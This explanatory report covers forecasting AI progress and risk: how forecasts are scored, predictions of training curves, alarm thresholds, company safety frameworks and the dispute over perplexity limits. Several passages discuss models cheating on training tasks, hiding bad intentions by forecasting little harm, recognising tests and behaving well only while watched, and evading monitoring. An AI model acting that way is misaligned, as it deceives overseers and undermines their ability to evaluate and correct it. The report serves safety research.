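If an epidemic ends up with 1,000 cases, a model whose 90th percentile was 5,000 gets a penalty of 400, and one whose 90th percentile was 500,000 gets 49,900. But both models may confidently and correctly answer "yes" when asked whether there will be more than 100 cases. In an early version of the FreeCiv test, more capable models did worse on percentiles (−0.42) but better on yes-or-no questions (+0.45). Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that ForecastBench has only yes-or-no questions, so it could miss this weakness. The Forecasting Research Institute planned to add questions about percentiles in fall 2026.

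Whether greater capability harms forecasts may depend on the details of the test. When Lee and colleagues used new FreeCiv questions and many replays of each game in November, more capable models did better on percentiles (+0.59). They also found that upper percentiles were usually too low. Outcomes should exceed a good 75th-percentile forecast about 25% of the time, but they did so 56% of the time at the longest range in FreeCiv and 82% of the time for measles 20 weeks ahead.

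The measles results seem to conflict, since both papers used the same 1,339 seasons. Both can be right if models usually forecast too few cases but sometimes forecast far too many. The share of outcomes that exceed the forecast counts every season equally, while a few enormous errors can dominate the average penalty. Anyone who asks a model for the 90th percentile of next year's time horizon should therefore check both how often its past forecasts were too low and how far the others overshot.

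### AI progress and training runs

AI progress is also a case of rapid growth, and AI forecasters seem to have underestimated it so far. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem that year. AI apparently solved one in September. One surprise at 5% proves little, but Alexander says both groups have underestimated AI progress every year. Todd's longer record of similar misses covers mostly human forecasts, so we can't tell from it whether AI forecasters did better or worse. A model's training data ends months before anyone asks it for a forecast, so unless it searches carefully, it may start from an outdated picture of what AI can do.

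Forecasting a single training run is a narrower task with far more data. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again*, showed 11 language models the first 20% of 682 real runs, along with the settings and a description or excerpts of the code. The models predicted eight later points on each curve. Their skill score is

S = 1 − R

where R is the forecast's error divided by the error of simply repeating the last observed value, averaged over the runs. A perfect forecast scores 1, and repeating the last value scores 0.

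| Type of run | Best language model | Best curve-fitting method |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth loss curves | 0.66 | 0.62 |
| Rewards in reinforcement learning | 0.43 | 0.13 |

Language models had little advantage on smooth curves over a method that used no information about the experiment. They were much better on noisy rewards, partly because they could use the experiment's description and code. In another test, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 were given descriptions of code changes that took effect only after the first 20% of a run. They correctly ranked all 36 pairs of runs, whereas picking the run that was then ahead was right 46% of the time. Information about related runs reduced errors on loss curves by 39%, but giving the models tools added little. Companies that keep good records of past runs could therefore benefit most from this kind of forecasting.

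None of the methods reliably identified failing runs in advance, which is the warning a safety team would most want. A failed run in this study is also one that trained badly rather than one that produced a dangerous model. A forecaster could accurately predict rising rewards without foreseeing that the model being trained would earn them by cheating. A better test for safety would show forecasting models the start of a run and ask how often the finished model will cheat.

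### When models forecast models like themselves

AIRO also asks its four models how much harm misaligned AI will cause, so they are forecasting the behaviour of models much like themselves. None of the results above measures how accurate such forecasts are.

Betley and colleagues found that models can describe tendencies they picked up in training, which is indirect evidence that a model may have information about itself that outsiders lack. But the models AISI questioned often didn't describe their own cheating as wrong. A model that doesn't classify an action as cheating may forecast a low rate of cheating even if it accurately predicts the action. Questions should therefore describe the behaviour itself, such as deleting another team's file without reporting it.

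Models' forecasts may also be biased. A model that was hiding bad intentions would have a reason to forecast little harm, and nobody could catch it by waiting for a catastrophe to resolve the question. A model could also forecast too much harm because it was trained on so much fiction and commentary about AI turning against people. Taking the median of several models' forecasts gives limited protection. Suppose two models from one company give 4% and 8%, and two from another both give 6%, so the median is 6%. If the 8% forecast changes to 1%, the median falls only to 5%, but if both of that company's forecasts change to 1%, it falls to 3.5%.

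Researchers could test for such bias by asking each model, before a round of cheating tests, how often it and the other companies' models will cheat, giving every model the same information. A model that predicts its own cheating more accurately than the other models predict it probably has useful self-knowledge. A model that is accurate about the others but consistently underestimates its own cheating should not forecast misalignment for a dashboard. The tasks would have to look like ordinary work, because a model that recognised the test could make its own forecast come true by behaving well until the test ended.

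## Matching the method to the question and allowing for error

A safety team can try to answer the same question by fitting a curve, surveying a panel of experts and asking an AI model, and get three different answers. The weight each answer deserves depends mostly on what people have measured so far. Fitting a curve requires a series of past results, while a panel requires only people willing to answer, so teams end up using panels for the questions with the least data.

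| Question | Method to start with | Main way it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue and adoption | Trend in published figures, adjusted by a panel | Someone later revises the starting figure |
| Test scores | S-curve through general ability, with high elicitation | The pace of progress changes |
| Uplift | Trial with and without the model | The harmless task is too unlike the real one |
| Situational awareness | Direct tests of the newest models, checked against internal signals | The model recognises a test but doesn't show it |
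| Rare failures in use | Extrapolation from the highest elicitation probabilities | Users make requests that testers didn't try |
| Many agents together | Trials of whole groups | Too few groups to reveal a rare failure |
| Catastrophe | Panel of experts and superforecasters, with AI models for frequent updates | Nobody can score the answers, and forecasters share the same evidence |

Companies often publish revenue and usage figures, so the trend in those figures is a sensible starting point for a forecast. Panelists can then account for news that the trend doesn't reflect, such as a planned price cut.

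For test scores, the backtest by Pimpale and colleagues favours release dates combined with a measure of general ability. A change of pace can still cause large errors. Epoch AI's capability index rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 a year afterwards, so a forecast that extended the earlier trend for two years would have been 14 points too low. For comparison, the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 is only 20 points.

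Uplift depends on people as well as models, so measuring it calls for a trial with human participants. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, suggests having novices simulate the core steps of a biological attack. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend also having the model do the task alone, to show whether the person contributes anything. They want trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters, because missing a dangerous model is worse than raising a false alarm.

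Situational awareness has no reliable trend yet, so forecasters have to test recent models directly. The rate of rare failures has to be extrapolated from smaller tests, because no tester can run a billion queries. Trials of whole groups of agents are expensive, so much of the evidence about them has to come from investigations of real incidents. Catastrophes have no past cases, so forecasters can only rely on informed opinion.

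### When two methods disagree

A second method is worth running when it could fail for a different reason from the first, so a trend pairs well with a panel. For the time horizon at the end of 2026, the newer trend gave 5.9 hours and the panel's experts gave 3.4. The experts' lower figure would add information if they expected something specific that the trend didn't reflect, such as a shortage of chips, but not if they had merely extended an older trend. Organisers can find out which by collecting reasons along with forecasts.

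Testers should compare a forecast of rare failures with what monitors find after release. Suppose they predict five dangerous answers in 100,000 uses, and the monitor finds 20. If the forecast were right and the failures independent, the probability of seeing 20 or more would be less than one in a million. The testers can look for the cause by replaying the real queries in the test environment. If the model fails as often as it did in use, the original test queries were unrepresentative. If it behaves well, it may be recognising the test. If most of the 20 came from one group of agents, the assumption of independence was wrong. Finding no failures would also be suspicious, since the probability of that would be less than 1% under the same assumptions. The monitor may be missing them.

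Results can also disagree for reasons discussed earlier. A probe may detect a signal that a model hides or doesn't use, and a trial may show less uplift than would be expected from public scores because written tests leave out laboratory skill.

Agreement means little if both methods draw on the same sources, and some disagreements don't matter, because both forecasts lead to the same decision.

### From a probability to a precaution

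Suppose a precaution costs 1 and completely prevents a loss of 50. If the loss would otherwise happen with probability p, the precaution saves 50p on average, so it pays when

50p > 1, or p > 2%

Forecasts of 0.1% and 1.9% then call for the same decision, despite being 19-fold apart, while 1.9% and 2.1% call for different ones.

Few precautions work completely. If one removes a share e of the risk, C is its cost and L is the loss, it pays when

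p > C / (eL)

A precaution that costs 1 and removes half of the risk is worth taking only if p is above 4%. The expert panel's median for an AI catastrophe by 2050 was 2%, and the median of the AI models on the Automated AI Risk Outlook was 6%. The disagreement does matter here, because the precaution is worth taking at the models' median but not at the experts'.

The cost and the probability must cover the same period. A complete safeguard against a 6% risk by 2050 prevents an expected loss of 3, so it is worth buying if it costs 1 once. If it costs 1 every year, the total by 2050 is 24, which is far more than the loss it prevents.

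The rule also determines whether to use a panel's mean or its median. In the earlier example of nine forecasts of 0.1% and one of 20%, the mean (2.1%) is above the threshold but the median (0.1%) is not. A government that considers all ten forecasts equally credible should use the mean and pay, because the expected loss depends on the average probability.

Taking an unneeded precaution wastes at most 1, while skipping a needed one can lead to a loss up to 49 greater than taking it would. The rule already accounts for this difference, so forecasters shouldn't also inflate their estimates.

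### Setting the alarm early enough

The earlier formula for when to start work on a safeguard allowed only for the time needed to build it. A company's warning level also has to allow for the gap between tests and for imperfect elicitation. Suppose that:

- models become dangerous at a time horizon of 48 hours;
- the horizon doubles every four months;
- the company tests its models every four months;
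- the safeguard takes four months to build;
- better elicitation could make the measured horizon half as long again.

The last point lowers the limit on the company's own tests to 48/1.5, or 32 hours. The gap between tests and the time to build add up to eight months, or two doublings, which divides 32 by four. In general,

alarm level = (T / m) × 2^(−(I + L)/d)

where m is the elicitation factor and I is the interval between tests. As in the earlier formula, T is the dangerous level, L the time to build the safeguard and d the doubling time. The alarm belongs at 8 hours. In the worst case, a test just misses it:

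| Month | Company's measured horizon | Horizon with the best elicitation | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 8 hours | 12 hours | No alarm |
| 4 | 16 hours | 24 hours | Alarm, and work starts |
| 8 | 32 hours | 48 hours | Safeguard ready |

There is no slack in this schedule, and the answer depends heavily on the doubling time.

| Doubling time | Alarm level |
|---|---|
| 7 months | 14.5 hours |
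| 4 months | 8 hours |
| 104 days | 6.3 hours |
| 2 months | 2 hours |

An alarm can also come too early. If the doubling time turned out to be seven months, a safeguard begun at 8 hours could be ready ten months before anyone needed it. Suppose a month without needed protection is 50 times as bad as a month of unneeded protection. The expected harm is then lowest when the chance of being late is 1 in 51, or about 2%. The company should therefore plan for a pace near the fast end of the plausible range. The lower end of METR's 95% interval for the recent doubling time is 104 days, which puts the alarm at about 6 hours. Even that doesn't allow for another change of pace.

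The formula also leaves out measurement error, which can be large. METR's interval for Claude Opus 4.6 ran from below this alarm to above the danger level. More tasks of the right length would narrow the interval. A low alarm is also easier to measure, because METR's measurements became unreliable above 16 hours, well short of 48.

### Margins in company frameworks

Anthropic used to set a fixed margin for error. The first version of its safety framework, from 2023, called for a sixfold buffer in training scale between current models and dangerous ones, with tests every three months. According to Anthropic's history of the policy (2026), a review in October 2024 found that the company had not designed its tests in one domain to establish this buffer. It could not predict a buffer confidently with its techniques, so it had relied on observation and rough predictions. Some tests also lacked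 basic elicitation, such as prompting the model to reason in writing.

The company replaced the buffer with a requirement to estimate informally how further progress would affect results. It also extended the testing interval to six months, saying that three had led to rushed work. In the example above, the longer interval alone would lower the alarm from 9.5 hours to 5.7. But if the extra time let testers close the whole elicitation gap, the alarm could rise back to 8.5, so slower but better tests may be a reasonable trade-off.

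The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), took effect on July 8 and sets no numerical margin. It requires a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must publish a separate analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. Anthropic says in the policy that it can't yet specify in detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

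One threshold does include a forecast. Anthropic will treat AI research as automated to a dangerous degree if it observes "or expects" a doubling in the pace of AI progress that plausibly comes largely from automation. The pace must double relative to both the pace Anthropic would otherwise expect and the fastest sustained pace before AI contributed much to research. Whether progress meets the threshold depends heavily on the baseline. Measured against Epoch AI's 8 points a year, the later pace of 15 was already close to a doubling, but if 15 is the baseline, the trigger is 30. A revision in July also clarified that progress at a constant pace would not count, even if it would have been much slower without AI.

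Anthropic's policy now requires less of the company after a warning than it once did. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that earlier versions committed the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level of capability. The current policy requires delay mainly when Anthropic has a clear lead with a highly capable model, or when all its competitors can make strong arguments that their models are safe. Anthropic may still choose to pause in other cases. It argues that if one company stopped alone, the least careful developers might set the pace of AI development.

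OpenAI and Google DeepMind also describe thresholds in words. Vaccaro and colleagues cite OpenAI's threshold of "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices creating biological threats, and Google's threshold of assistance with "high impact cyber attacks". A forecaster can't calculate a margin below either threshold without first choosing a test and a number. The companies' methods differ too much for anyone to compare their results.

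In their review of twelve frameworks, Stelling and colleagues argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous capabilities may arrive unexpectedly. Overall scores ranged from 8% to 34%. Anthropic's framework scored highest, but the review predates its 2026 rewrite. In many frameworks, the company says only that it "may consider" a step such as pausing development. A forecaster could warn such a company in time and still be unable to predict whether it would act.

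### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's leaders want a trigger that all companies would share. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text and whose logarithm is the pretraining loss described earlier. Companies would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone for this is a successor to the monitors that read models' written reasoning.

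Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman made a broader argument in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would require safeguards before each increase in capability.

The first two columns below come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), a summary of Pachocki's figures. The third column converts each loss into the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gives to the actual next token.

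| Log-perplexity | Model or expected result | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | 37% |
| 0.91 | GPT-4 | 40% |
| 0.76 | Model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics | 47% |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative capabilities expected | 50% to 51% |

Going from 0.76 to 0.70 would take under five months at the pace that Cotra and Denain calculated for the period since February 2026, and 2.7 years at the earlier pace. At the faster pace, companies that agreed on a limit at 0.70 would need to start on the safeguards almost immediately or risk a long stop while they built them.

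Perplexity has advantages as an alarm. It keeps falling after models have solved most of a benchmark's tasks. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the view that it works better than a limit on computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. Perplexity also measures a model before the later training that shapes its behaviour, so evaluation awareness probably distorts it less than it distorts an ordinary safety test.

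Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4. He welcomed the data and published Anthropic's own loss curve, but objected to basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the three objections.

1. **Loss misses later training.** GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 and a lower capability score, 137 against 149, so the limit would have stopped the weaker model first.
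2. **Companies could game it.** A developer could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable, at almost no cost.
3. **It would push companies towards reinforcement learning.** Kaplan considers this the riskier route, because a flawed training task can reward bad behaviour. Anthropic has thousands of such tasks and says there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents.

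Caputo raised the first objection in January 2025, warning in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that planned laws assumed progress comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning. Ivanov has since estimated how much this matters in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, by comparing downloadable reasoning models with the same perplexity. Their scores on the Epoch index still rose 52% as fast as those of the best downloadable models overall (95% interval 35% to 75%). If that holds for the leading companies, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov doubts that the result would carry over exactly, because companies under a cap would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

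That is a strong reason not to rely on perplexity alone, but halving the speed of progress would still be valuable. In the warning example, doubling every eight months instead of every four would raise the alarm level from 8 hours to 16. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) similarly think the limit would help if a reasonable third party enforced it, although other ways of slowing progress would work better.

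Larsen and colleagues also take gaming seriously. In their deliberately silly example, a model that never writes the letter Z could be extremely capable but would have infinite perplexity. Auditors would catch that, but they might struggle to spot an unusual training objective or a subtle choice of data. Larsen and colleagues also worry that companies would keep discovering better training methods without using them. Capabilities could jump if the limit ended or someone stole the methods.

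Differences in tokenization also make it hard to compare companies' models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict words equally well, with an average loss of 1.2 per word. If one uses 1.5 tokens per word and the other uses 2, their losses per token are 0.8 and 0.6, so only the second breaks a limit that forbids losses below 0.7 per token. Measuring loss per character on a shared set of texts would remove most of this difference.

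Kaplan would also track a model's overall capability after training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Lorica likewise wants more attention to AI's share of development work and to the quality of monitoring. These measures are closer to the dangers the limits are meant to address, but measuring overall capability and the ability to evade monitoring depends on tests that a situationally aware model might recognise.

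Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has added a rule that doesn't require measuring capability. *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones, and that it has delayed its next pretraining run by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. If the horizon doubles every four months, it grows by only about 8% in 14 days. The wait gives the company time for extra tests, but not for a safeguard that takes four months.

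Pachocki refers to "perplexity and other measurements" without saying how to combine them, and how they are combined may matter more than which measure comes first. Suppose a danger arises in 5% of periods, and each of two independent alarms detects 80% of dangers and goes off in 10% of safe periods. As before, each precaution is a loss of 1 and each missed danger is a loss of 50.

| Rule | Dangers missed | Safe periods with an alarm | Average cost per period |
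|---|---|---|---|
| Use one alarm | 20% | 10% | 0.64 |
| Act if either rings | 4% | 19% | 0.33 |
| Act only if both ring | 36% | 1% | 0.94 |

Because missing a dangerous model does much more harm than a false alarm, companies should act when any one measure crosses its limit. A limit on capability could then stop a model like o3 even if its loss stayed within the limit. In practice, measures are not independent. Loss and capability scores usually improve together, so the best second measure is probably of something quite different, such as the ability to evade monitoring.
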